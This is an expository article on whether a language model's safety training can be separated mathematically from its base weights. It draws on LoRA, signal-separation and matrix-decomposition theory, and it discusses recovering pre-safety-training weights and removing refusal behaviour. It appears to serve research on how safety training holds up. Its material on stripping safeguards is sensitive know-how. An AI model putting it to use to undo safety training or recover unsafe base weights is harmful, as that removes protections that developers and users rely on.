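# When safety training can be mathematically separated from a base model's weights

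## Weights, updates and three different separation problems

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to answer other requests acceptably. Developers carry it out after the model has learned language from a very large body of text, and it changes the weights, the numbers set by that earlier training. The finished model's weights are therefore the earlier weights plus a change. Whether the two can be separated again, and under what assumptions, is a question for signal separation and matrix decomposition, the branches of mathematics that deal with sums whose individual terms nobody has observed. Developers often publish only the finished model, and Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) point out in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that this practice relies on the assumption that nobody can recover the earlier, less safe one.

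### From text prediction to a safety-trained model

A language model consists of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is multiplication. The layer takes a list of k numbers and turns it into a list of d numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights form a table with d rows and k columns, called the weight matrix, and training adjusts them. These tables are large. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly published model with 7 billion parameters whose layers work on lists of 4,096 numbers, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in it holds 16,777,216 weights.

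In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text gathered mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with a further-trained model using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the further-trained model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

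This further training, called post-training, has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers and then adjusts the language model towards high scores. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the scoring model. It teaches the language model to prefer the better of two candidate answers (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). A newer stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as in mathematics. Lambert counts safety among the early successes of preference training, but safety can also be trained in other ways. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, produce safety-tuned models by fine-tuning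 base models on answers labelled safe.

The line between base and post-trained models is also less sharp than the names suggest. Olmo 3 went through three stages before its developers called it a base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, and a final stage on long documents. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. "Base model" therefore means the model as it was before whichever training stage is under discussion.

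Write W₀ for a weight matrix of the base and W for the same matrix after training. The update is the difference, ΔW = W − W₀, also written M, and so

trained weights = base weights + update.

This is true by definition, since any two matrices of the same shape differ by some matrix, so we can't yet conclude anything from it about what the update looks like. If there were several training stages, their updates add up, and the finished model contains only the total. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) gives a rough idea of the update's size, though for a fine-tuned decision model and not a chat assistant. The weights had size 1427.2, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and fine-tuning moved them by 6.34, less than 0.5 per cent.

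### Rank, sparsity and LoRA on a small matrix

Here is a base matrix with three rows and three columns, an update, and their sum.

| Row | Base W₀ | Update M | Trained W₀ + M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.2, 0.1, 1.2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.4, 3.2, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 |

Every row of M is a multiple of (2, 1, 2), with multipliers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. So although M has nine entries, it computes only one number from an input (x₁, x₂, x₃). It adds that number, 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, times (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) to the layer's output. For the input (1, 0, −1) the number is zero, so the update has no effect. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, so M has rank one. The base and the sum of base and update both have rank three, the maximum for a three-by-three matrix. More generally, *An Overview of Low-Rank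 Structures* (2025) notes that an update can have low rank while base plus update still has full rank. The low rank of the update therefore can't be seen from the trained matrix alone.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an output direction, an input direction and a positive number, the singular value, that measures its size. The output directions are at right angles to one another, as are the input directions, and the pieces are ordered by size. The rank of the matrix equals the number of non-zero singular values. M has just one piece, with singular value 0.9, output direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and input direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

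A small change to a matrix can change its strict rank, though. Adding to M a second piece with singular value 0.01 raises the rank to two, even though the first piece still accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the squared size. For real updates, people therefore often use an effective rank, the smallest number of leading pieces that reproduces some chosen share of the size or some chosen behaviour. These two criteria can give different ranks, because a small piece may have a large effect on what the model does.

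An update can be simple by having low rank or by being sparse, which means leaving most individual weights unchanged. Neither property implies the other. M has rank one but changes all nine entries, whereas an update that adds 0.3 to each of the three diagonal entries leaves the other six unchanged but has rank three. In practice, sparsity needs a stated tolerance, because storage in low precision rounds very small changes away. Sparsity can also vary greatly within one model. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuning left 81 per cent of the entries in the embedding table (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) identical to the last bit, compared with 6 or 7 per cent in the layers sampled.

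Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the update to low rank from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze W₀ and instead train two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The update is their product BA, whose rank cannot exceed r. In the example, r is 1, B is the column (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and A is the row (2, 1, 2). On GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could be enough. They were adapting the model to tasks such as turning questions into database queries, so applying the finding to safety training would require further evidence. LoRA is still in use, and Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes a rank-32 update that adapts a 27-billion-parameter model to coding. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ and publish only the sum.

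How much freedom does an update of rank r have? A general matrix with d rows and k columns has dk free numbers. LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) counts them, which is already far fewer, but this figure is slightly too high. Double every entry of B and halve every entry of A, and the product is the same. More generally, take any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns: BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. *On characteristic rank for matrix and tensor completion* (2020) gives this non-uniqueness as the reason for the overcount. G has r² entries, and taking them off leaves

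r(d + k) − r² = r(d + k − r).

Building such a matrix row by row confirms the formula. The first r independent rows can be chosen freely, which takes rk numbers. Each of the other d − r rows must be a mixture of those, with r coefficients, which adds r(d − r) numbers. The total is again r(d + k − r). For M, that means three numbers for the first row and one multiplier for each of the two rows below it, or five in all, compared with nine for a general 3 × 3 matrix.

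The reduction in free numbers is greater for larger matrices. Horwitz and colleagues use LoRA of rank 64 on the language model Mistral-7B. An update of that rank to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 520,192 free numbers, about 3 per cent of the 16.8 million entries. The low-rank assumption places dk − r(d + k − r) = (d − r)(k − r) conditions on the update, which a separation method can use. In the small example there are four conditions, so the first row and first column of M determine the remaining four entries.

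### Three problems that are easily confused

In the first case, the developer has published the base weights, W₀. Anyone can then subtract W₀ from the trained weights to get the update. Subtracting the update from the trained weights recovers W₀, which was already available. Hu and colleagues recommend this as a convenient way to switch a model from one task to another, since a user can subtract BA and add a different product. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from every stage of Olmo 3, so anyone can compute each stage's update separately.

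The only real danger here is subtracting the wrong checkpoint, so knowing roughly what kind of model the base was is no substitute for having its weights. *Unmerge* (2026) tested this on an image classifier, using a method for making networks forget that starts from the difference between fine-tuned and initial weights. Replacing the true initial checkpoint with a different pretrained one ruined every variant of the method, because the difference then included the gap between two unrelated pretraining runs. Subtracting nothing did much less harm, once the strength of the correction had been retuned.

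**Recovering the base** becomes a problem when the base is unavailable. Ettinger and colleagues mention, for example, that Qwen 3 32B, a strong Chinese model with public weights, has no released base. Horwitz and colleagues define the task for LoRA. An outsider has several models that started from the same base, with each BA merged into the weights, but has neither the base nor any of the factors. The goal is to produce matrices that differ from the true base by less than a chosen small error. To do this, they look for one shared matrix and a separate low-rank remainder for each model.

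An outsider who has only a single trained model cannot separate the update from the base, even knowing that the update has rank one. In the small example, the outsider sees nine numbers but needs to find fourteen, nine for the base and five for the update. Subtracting the true M gives the true base. But a matrix with 0.1 in every entry also has rank one, and subtracting it gives another candidate base that fits the observation just as well, with first row 2.1, 0, 1.1.

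**Finding the safety part** of an update remains a problem even when the base and trained models are both public. The update that turns a base model into an assistant also makes it keep to a dialogue, follow instructions and write in a certain style. Isolating safety would mean splitting the update again, as M = M_safety + M_rest. Ponkshe and colleagues computed the updates of five models from the Llama and Qwen families, used SVD to identify their leading directions, and looked for directions specific to safety, but found none.

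Isolating M_safety is a different problem from recovering the base. The base once existed as a file, so a candidate for it is right or wrong to a certain number of decimals. M_safety never existed as a file, so someone has to define what counts as the safety part. It could be the part whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests without changing its mathematics scores, but a different test may lead to a different part. Although M_safety and M_rest add as matrices, their effects on behaviour do not, because the network applies nonlinear steps between multiplications. The effect of M_safety on the model's answers can therefore depend on whether M_rest is present.

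**Reversing the behaviour** requires much less than either of the other two problems. The aim is a model that acts like the base again, whatever its weights. Many settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two internal units of a network, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, rearranges the weights but leaves every answer unchanged. Reversal also requires no separation, since further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, as Ponkshe and colleagues note from earlier work. Recovering the base exactly restores its behaviour, but someone who has got a model to stop refusing may know nothing about its earlier weights. The uniqueness theorems of signal separation therefore apply to recovering a missing base and dividing a known update. Subtraction from a public base does not need them, and behavioural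 reversal can succeed where they do not apply.

### What it means for an answer to be identifiable

A quantity is identifiable when the observations and the stated assumptions together leave exactly one possible value for it. The equation 7 = a + b does not identify a and b on its own, because infinitely many pairs satisfy it. If we also assume that a is a multiple of 5 and that b is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, the only solution is a = 5, b = 2.

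The answer depends on the assumptions, which may be false. If the 7 really came from 3 + 4, the reasoning above still gives 5 and 2, with no sign of an error. If we instead assume that a is a multiple of 4 and b is between 0 and 3, the unique answer is 4 and 3. Weaker assumptions can narrow the possibilities without leaving only one. For example, if a and b are positive whole numbers, six pairs remain. For weight matrices, the corresponding assumption might be that the update has rank at most r, or that it leaves most weights unchanged. A proof of uniqueness is useful only to the extent that its assumption is true of the model in question.

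A base matrix can be identifiable but still hard to compute. A theorem may guarantee that only one base matrix fits a set of trained models, yet the search for it can get stuck. Similarly, a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two primes determines those primes, but finding them can take vastly more work than multiplying them did. The opposite mistake, assuming that an answer is unique because a program found it, is more dangerous. A program can always find two numbers that add up to 7, for example, but many other pairs have the same sum.

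A solution can be identifiable but still sensitive to noise. Suppose we observe that a + b = 7 and a + 1.001b = 7.002. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 2, so a = 5. If rounding turns 7.002 into 7.003, the solution becomes b = 3 and a = 4. An error of 0.001 in the data changes each answer by 1 because the two equations are so similar that the second adds almost no information. Published weights are also rounded, so when two models have nearly identical updates, small rounding errors can cause similarly large errors in the recovered base weights.

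## When signal separation theory guarantees a unique answer

Mathematicians have worked out which assumptions guarantee a unique solution to two problems that resemble separating the base from the update. Blind source separation recovers signals from several recordings that mix them in unknown proportions. Low-rank plus sparse decomposition splits a single matrix into the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one.

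### Unmixing recordings

In the standard example, which Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, also uses, two loudspeakers play different pieces of music and two microphones each record a mixture of both. Write the pieces of music as the two rows of a matrix S, with one column for each moment. The recordings form a matrix X of the same shape, and a mixing matrix A holds the strength with which each loudspeaker reaches each microphone. (This A has nothing to do with the LoRA factor of the same name.) Then

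X = AS.

Anyone who knew A could multiply X by its inverse and get the music. But here both A and S are unknown, and any invertible matrix G fits between them:

X = AS = (AG)(G⁻¹S).

One choice of G replaces the sources with "the first piece minus the second" and "the second piece". If the mixing strengths are adjusted to match, these two signals reproduce both recordings perfectly. The two factors of a LoRA update have the same freedom.

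Part of the freedom is unavoidable. G can swap the two pieces, or double the volume of one and halve its strength at both microphones, without changing the recordings. The recordings therefore can't determine the order of the pieces or how loud each one was at the source. The goal of the theory is to show that everything else is determined.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other. This rules out the odd signals above, because "the first minus the second" tends to be low when the second piece has a high value.

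Suppose we use only the weakest consequence of independence, that the sources are uncorrelated, and fix their scale by giving each a variance of one. The covariances of the recordings then determine A only up to a rotation. With n sources and n microphones, these covariances form the matrix AAᵀ (A times its transpose). This matrix is symmetric, so it holds n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers, while A has n². The difference, n(n − 1)/2, is the number of angles that describe a rotation in n dimensions. Every rotation Q leaves the covariances unchanged, since (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AAᵀ.

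Requiring full independence can rule out the rotations too. Suppose two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the pair (s₁, s₂) is always a corner of a square. Rotating by 45 degrees gives t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are still uncorrelated, but t₂ is zero whenever t₁ is not, so they are not independent and the rotation is ruled out. If the sources are instead Gaussian (following the bell curve) with equal variances, their pairs form a round cloud, and any rotation gives two independent Gaussians again. The recordings then give no information about which rotation is correct.

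Forré proves the resulting theorem, which goes back to Pierre Comon in 1994. It assumes as many recordings as sources, an invertible mixing matrix A, no noise, and independent sources that are not constant. If at most one source is Gaussian, the mixing matrices of any two solutions satisfy A₂ = A₁PΛ, where P reorders the columns and Λ rescales them. One Gaussian source is allowed because mixing it into another recovered source would make the two dependent. Two Gaussian sources, scaled to equal variance, can be rotated into a different independent pair, so the solution is no longer unique. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states the classical result as an equivalence, then treats the harder case of more sources than recordings, where uniqueness depends on the mixing matrix.

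Kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that equals zero for a Gaussian, illustrates how a search can find the sources. If independent sources have variance one and enter a mixture with weights wⱼ whose squares add up to one, the kurtosis of the mixture is the sum of wⱼ⁴ times the kurtosis of source j. A source that is +1 or −1 has kurtosis −2, while the rotated signal t₁ has kurtosis −1. No mixture can have kurtosis farther from zero than the most extreme source, so a search for the direction with the most extreme kurtosis finds a source. Forré notes that the theorem holds under weaker conditions than this search requires. For example, the theorem covers a variable that is zero two thirds of the time and otherwise a or −a with equal chance, which has kurtosis zero but is not Gaussian.

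### What can do the work of non-Gaussian sources

Even Gaussian sources can be separable if the recordings contain other information. Ogawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage*, consider the set of all transformations that leave every observed statistic unchanged. Adding a statistic restricts this set to the transformations that also leave the new statistic unchanged. This holds whether the new statistic describes the shape of the distributions or comes from more varied observations.

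Music, for example, has a memory, and one can compare the recordings with a delayed copy of themselves. After a preliminary rescaling that turns the mixing matrix into a rotation H, the covariance between the recordings and their delayed copy is

R = HDHᵀ,

where D is diagonal and holds each source's correlation with its own past. The columns of H are then the eigenvectors of R. If all the diagonal entries of D differ, these are unique up to order and sign, even for Gaussian sources. If two entries are equal, the rotation between those two sources survives. The sources have to differ from each other in the statistic that is meant to separate them.

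Ogawa and Matsumoto tested this with three Gaussian sources whose correlations from one step to the next were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. They measured how strongly the observed statistics respond to the rotation that affects them least. The response grew as they used more delays, up to seven, with smaller gains towards the end. In a separate experiment, they used no delays, only statistics that depend on the shape of the distributions, and the response collapsed when the sources were Gaussian. They also report that sources closer to Gaussian needed more delays. This result is harder to interpret because it rests on covariances alone, which at a fixed variance do not in theory depend on the shape of a distribution, so the effect may partly come from the finite sample.

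A sparse mixing matrix can also replace non-Gaussian sources. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, start from the fact that rotating a matrix with many zeros usually fills some of them in. Of all the matrices A that give the observed covariances, they therefore choose the one with the fewest non-zero entries. Their theorem guarantees that this is the true one, up to order and sign, under three assumptions:

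- The positions of the non-zero entries in any two columns differ in more than one place.
- Some reordering of rows and columns makes the matrix triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal. (The search considers only matrices of this kind.)
- The covariances satisfy no equations by numerical accident. This holds with probability one if the non-zero entries come from a continuous distribution.

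A small example shows that the first assumption is also necessary. Let A have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its first column has non-zero entries in rows 1 and 2, and its second only in row 2, so their non-zero positions differ in just one place. The matrix with rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0, 1.414) gives the same covariances, up to rounding, and also has three non-zero entries, so we cannot choose between the two matrices by counting zeros.

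Even if the sources are not independent, blocks of them can still be identified. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows sources to depend on each other and to act on the observations through an unknown nonlinear function. It proves that, for any two groups of observed variables, the sources that affect both groups can be disentangled from those that affect only one. Individual sources are recoverable only if the pattern of influences is diverse enough.

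*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) applies the theory to neural networks' activations, the numbers a network computes from an input, rather than to their weights. It proves that a classifier with enough internal dimensions recovers the hidden variables behind its data, but only up to a linear mixture, so a matrix like G is still undetermined. One way to remove this ambiguity is to assume that at most k hidden variables are non-zero at a time and that the measurement matrix sends no non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero. Two different sets of hidden values then cannot give the same measurement, because their difference would be such a vector. These assumptions are at least of the right kind for activations, since a network can process millions of inputs and each yields a new sample.

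### Splitting one matrix into a low-rank and a sparse part

The other family of theorems needs only one observed matrix, M, and assumes that

M = L + E,

where L has low rank and E is sparse. In an example from Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, each column of M is a frame from a surveillance camera. The background hardly changes from frame to frame and has low rank, while people walking past change a few pixels and form the sparse part. Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the best low-rank approximation to a matrix, and a single grossly wrong entry can ruin it. The robust version tries to recover L exactly in spite of such entries.

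There are twice as many unknown entries as observed ones, but the low rank of L limits the values its entries can take together. Let L be the rank-one matrix from the previous section, with rows (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and let E be zero except for a 1 in the top left corner. The observed first row is then (1.2, 0.1, 0.2). Given the other entries, a rank-one matrix must have 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 in that corner, so the remaining 1 belongs to E. Changing any other single entry would not reduce the rank to one, so if we know that L has rank one and E has one non-zero entry, only one split is possible.

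A matrix M = L + E does not split uniquely into a low-rank part L and a sparse part E if L has only one non-zero entry. Such a matrix has rank one and is as sparse as a non-zero matrix can be, so it could equally well belong to either part. The split also fails if E fills a whole column. Suppose the first column of E is the negative of the first column of L, and the other columns of E are zero. The sum then has zeros in its first column and a rank no higher than that of L, so it looks like a low-rank matrix with no sparse part.

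Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, turn these failures into a general condition. Let Ω(E) be the set of all matrices whose non-zero entries lie only where E has non-zero entries. Let T(L) be the set of all sums of two matrices, one with columns built from the columns of L and the other with rows built from the rows of L. These are the tangent spaces, the directions in which E can change without becoming less sparse and L can change, to a first approximation, without gaining rank. The condition is

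Ω(E) ∩ T(L) = {0},

meaning that the two sets share only the zero matrix. If a non-zero matrix N were in both, adding N to E and subtracting it from L would give another split with the same sum. For someone who knows both tangent spaces, the condition is necessary and sufficient for uniqueness.

Two numbers make the condition easier to work with. Let ξ(L) be the largest absolute value an entry can have in a matrix in T(L) whose largest singular value is at most 1. It is small when L is spread out. Let μ(E) be the largest singular value a matrix in Ω(E) can have if none of its entries exceeds 1 in absolute value. It is small when no row or column of E has many non-zero entries. If the product μ(E)ξ(L) is below 1, the tangent spaces share only zero. If they shared a non-zero matrix N, we could scale it so that its largest singular value is 1. Because N is in T(L), its entries would be at most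 ξ(L) in absolute value. Because N is also in Ω(E), its largest singular value would then be at most μ(E)ξ(L), which contradicts the scaling because this product is less than 1.

In practice nobody knows the tangent spaces in advance, and finding the split is computationally intractable in general. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore solve a convex programme, a type of optimisation problem that has no false optima to get stuck in:

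minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖E‖₁ subject to L + E = M.

Here ‖L‖\* is the sum of the singular values of L and stands in for its rank. ‖E‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of E's entries and stands in for the number of non-zero entries. If μ(E)ξ(L) < 1/6, the true pair is the only solution when the weight λ is in a suitable range. That range depends on μ(E) and ξ(L), which the user does not know.

The theorem of Candès and colleagues uses the same programme with a fixed weight. It requires L to be incoherent, which means that its singular vectors are spread over many coordinates. For an n by n matrix L of rank r, put the r output directions from the singular value decomposition into the columns of U and the input directions into the columns of V. The incoherence parameter ν (μ in the original) is the smallest number for which

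- the squared entries in any row of U or of V add up to at most νr/n, and
- no entry of UVᵀ is larger in size than √(νr)/n.

ν is 16/9 for the 3 by 3 matrix L above and 9 for the matrix with a single non-zero entry. Its lowest possible value is 1, for directions whose entries all have the same size.

Candès and colleagues also assume that E has m non-zero entries in positions drawn uniformly at random, though their values may be anything. With λ = 1/√n, the programme then returns exactly L and E with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰, provided that

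rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ n / (ν (log n)²) and m ≤ ρₛ n².

The theorem establishes that positive constants c, ρᵣ and ρₛ exist but doesn't give their values. For n = 4,096, the weight is 1/64 and the limit on the rank is about 59 times ρᵣ/ν. This is a strong result about how the limits grow with n, since a fixed fraction of all entries may be wrong. But without values for the constants, it can't certify that a particular matrix of known rank is within the limits.

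Assuming random positions is convenient for damaged pixels but may be unrealistic in other settings. *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2018) instead limits the number of non-zero entries in each row and column of E. This allows fewer non-zero entries than the random case, by roughly a factor of the rank. Both this condition and a simpler one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues have explicit constants, so we can calculate how many non-zero entries each allows in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The table assumes the most favourable L, with all entries of its singular vectors equal in size.

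| Rank r of L | Non-zero entries allowed per row and column of E if their number times √(r/n) must be below 1/12 | Non-zero entries allowed if their number must be at most n/(15r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 273 |
| 4 | 2 | 68 |
| 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 64 | 0 | 4 |

The middle column uses the older condition, from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and the right-hand column uses the newer one, from Hsu and colleagues. At rank 64, which Horwitz and colleagues used for their LoRA updates to Mistral-7B, the older condition guarantees nothing, while the newer one allows four changed weights among the 4,096 in a row. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the programme may well succeed where neither holds. Hsu and colleagues also dispute the older paper's claim that its results extend to rectangular matrices simply by using the larger dimension for n. This matters for language models because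 many of their weight matrices are not square.

### How much noise the recovery tolerates

Matrices in practice are rounded, and none is exactly the sum of a low-rank and a sparse matrix. In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) therefore add a third term, M = L + E + Z. They assume only that the size of Z (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most δ, and they relax the programme so that L + E only has to be within δ of M. Under the same conditions as before, with sufficiently small constants, they prove that the sum of the squared errors in L and E is at most Cn²δ².

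This result guarantees that recovery is stable, meaning that the errors are at most proportional to the noise. But the factor can be large. In the explicit version of the result, the combined error is at most (8√5 n + √2)δ, which for n = 4,096 is about 73,000 times the noise. The bound therefore ensures that the error is smaller than the update only if the noise is less than about one part in 73,000 of the update. For a large weight matrix, a proof of stability alone doesn't guarantee useful accuracy, although the bound describes the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues report accurate recovery in simulations.

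For ICA, Forré shows that the distribution of the sources is still identifiable when the recordings contain Gaussian noise, up to order, scale and a constant shift, if no Gaussian component can be split off from any source and the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent. The exact value of a source at a given moment remains uncertain because there is noise in every recording.

### Why a single checkpoint is not enough

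The decomposition theorems would apply to the trained weights W = W₀ + M if one term had low rank and the other were sparse. M might well have one of these properties, but W₀ would then need the other, and pretrained matrices generally have neither. Pretraining leaves nearly all the weights nonzero, and the resulting matrices can have full rank.

A dense matrix is also unlikely to be the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. The rigidity of a matrix is the number of entries that must change to reduce its rank to k. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that for almost all n by n matrices this number is (n − k)², which is also the number of conditions that a rank of k places on the entries. For n = 4,096 and k = 64, that is 16,257,024 entries, or 97 per cent of the matrix, so the supposedly sparse part would be dense. Pretrained matrices are not random, so this count gives strong reason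 to expect the same of them but does not prove it.

The convex programme always has a solution, so it would still return two matrices that add up to W. But there would be no reason to think that either is the base model's weights.

ICA has a different problem. If each position in the matrix is treated as a moment in time, the base and the update are two sources, and the checkpoint is a single recording of both, with the single row (1, 1) as its mixing matrix. Forré points out that two sources can always be merged into one if their columns in the mixing matrix are proportional. With only one recording, each column is a single number, so the columns are proportional and the base and update merge. Even someone who knew the exact distributions of base weights and weight changes would have one number and two unknowns at each position. The next section covers several models trained from the same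 base, which provide several recordings and so change the problem.

The independence assumptions also have no clear counterpart in weights:

- **Many samples from one distribution.** ICA learns the distribution of X from many moments that all follow the same law. A base model is one particular set of numbers. Its entries can stand in for samples only if someone assumes that weights in different rows and columns follow a common law, although they do different jobs in the network. In an extreme case that Forré describes, every moment is a copy of the first. The usual measure of fit then has no maximum, so it selects no mixing matrix.
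- **Independent sources.** Two pieces of music know nothing of each other. An update is the result of training that began at W₀, and each step of that training depended on the weights at the time. Base and update are therefore dependent by construction.
- **Non-Gaussian sources.** One might hope that it's enough to find that the trained weights are not Gaussian. Ogawa and Matsumoto show that it isn't: without an assumption about the sources themselves, every rotation still fits a non-Gaussian mixture.
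- **Random positions.** Training chooses which weights change, and the changes may well be concentrated. If fine-tuning changes an embedding table mainly for the tokens that occur in its data, for instance, the changed entries fill whole rows, which is close to the failure case where E fills a column.

### What the theorems can do with a known update

If the base model's weights are public, subtracting them from the safety-trained weights gives the update M, and the theorems do apply to splitting M into L + E. Whether they guarantee a unique answer depends on the update's rank, sparsity and incoherence. A later section covers measurements of rank and sparsity. If an update meets all the conditions and the programme recovers L and E exactly, the result is a low-rank part, L, and a part with few non-zero entries, E.

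The theorems can't identify either part as safety training. Rank and sparsity describe how the numbers in a matrix are arranged, and the theorems' conditions don't involve what the model does with those numbers. In the surveillance video, people can call the low-rank part "background" because they know that the camera stands still and pedestrians move. To label the parts of an update in the same way, they would need to know that refusal training makes low-rank changes and everything else makes sparse ones, or the reverse. If training on dialogue format and training on refusals both made low-rank changes, both sets of changes would end up in L.

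Dividing L further brings back the ambiguity from the start of this section. The factors B and A of a low-rank matrix are not unique, so there are infinitely many ways to write it as a sum of rank-one pieces. The singular value decomposition selects one of them by requiring the directions to be at right angles. The pieces are then unique if the singular values differ, but training need not put refusals in one piece and politeness in another. Even if the rows of A satisfied the assumptions of ICA, ICA would return the pieces in no particular order, and someone would still have to test on the model what each piece does.

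## How several models trained from one base determine that base

Developers often train more than one model from the same base. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, design a scheme for a vendor that keeps its base weights secret and merges a different combination of low-rank updates into each licensee's copy, as a watermark for tracing leaks. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, consider several organisations that each adapt a model to private data and send a server only the finished weights. Someone who collects such models has several matrices that combine the same unknown base with different unknown updates.

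Write X_i for the weight matrix of model i:

X_i = W + M_i, with rank(M_i) ≤ r.

Here W is the branch point, the last set of weights that all the models share, and M_i is the total of all later changes to model i. (Earlier sections wrote W₀ for the base and W for the trained matrix.) If the base were instead W + D, the updates would be X_i − (W + D) = M_i − D. This alternative fits the observations if every M_i − D has rank at most r, so W is identifiable exactly when D = 0 is the only matrix that meets this condition.

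Subtracting one model from another removes the base, since X_i − X_j = M_i − M_j. He and colleagues build their method on such differences. But adding D to the base and subtracting it from every update doesn't change any of the differences, so they can't determine D on their own. Any information about D has to come from the limit on the rank.

### What one or two models leave open

One model is not enough to determine the base, as the first section showed, because X₁ − N is a possible base for any matrix N of rank at most r. This proposed base differs from the true one by D = M₁ − N, which has rank at most 2r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 64, the error involves at most 128 independent directions, but it can be arbitrarily large because nothing limits the size of N.

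With two models, consider

W′ = X₁ + X₂ − W.

Subtracting W′ from X₁ leaves W − X₂ = −M₂, and subtracting it from X₂ leaves −M₁. Changing the sign of a matrix doesn't change its rank, so W′ fits the two models exactly as well as W does. An outsider can't calculate W′ without knowing W, but its existence means that W isn't the only base that fits. W′ equals W only if M₂ = −M₁, and in that case X₁ is another possible base, because it leaves the updates 0 and −2M₁. So rank alone never determines the base of two trained models.

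Counting equations and unknowns suggests the opposite. The table shows this count for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and rank-64 updates, each of which has 520,192 free numbers.

| Models | Observed numbers | Unknown numbers | Free numbers left in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,777,216 | 17,297,408 | 520,192 |
| 2 | 33,554,432 | 17,817,600 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 50,331,648 | 18,337,792 | 0, if the updates are diverse |

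Two models supply almost twice as many numbers as there are unknowns, but 8,192 free numbers remain because the observed numbers are not all independent. The difference X₁ − X₂ has rank at most 2r, so it contains at most 2r(d + k − 2r) free numbers, far fewer than its dk entries. The two updates together have 2r(d + k − r) free numbers, which is 2r² more. With r = 64, that is the 8,192 in the table. W′ is therefore one of infinitely many rival bases.

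*Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (Block, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of such a family. The base is a 2 by 2 matrix of zeros. One update adds a 1 in the top left corner, and the other adds a 1 in the bottom right. Updates must have the form UUᵀ, so they are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. This rules out W′, whose updates −M₂ and −M₁ have negative eigenvalues, but a curve of other possible bases remains. One of them has rows (−0.5625, −0.9375) and (−0.9375, −0.5625). Subtracting it from the model with the 1 in the top left corner leaves the rows (1.5625, 0.9375) and (0.9375, 0.5625), a rank-one matrix of the permitted form. Subtracting it from the other model also leaves a rank-one matrix of that form.

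### How a third model settles the question

Let the base be a 3 by 3 matrix of zeros, and let M_i have a single 1 at place i on the diagonal. Write diag(a, b, c) for the matrix with these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

X₁ = diag(1, 0, 0), X₂ = diag(0, 1, 0), X₃ = diag(0, 0, 1).

The rival base W′ for the first two models is diag(1, 1, 0). Subtracting it from those models leaves diag(0, −1, 0) and diag(−1, 0, 0), both of rank one. But subtracting it from the third model, X₃, leaves diag(−1, −1, 1), which has rank three, so X₃ rules out W′.

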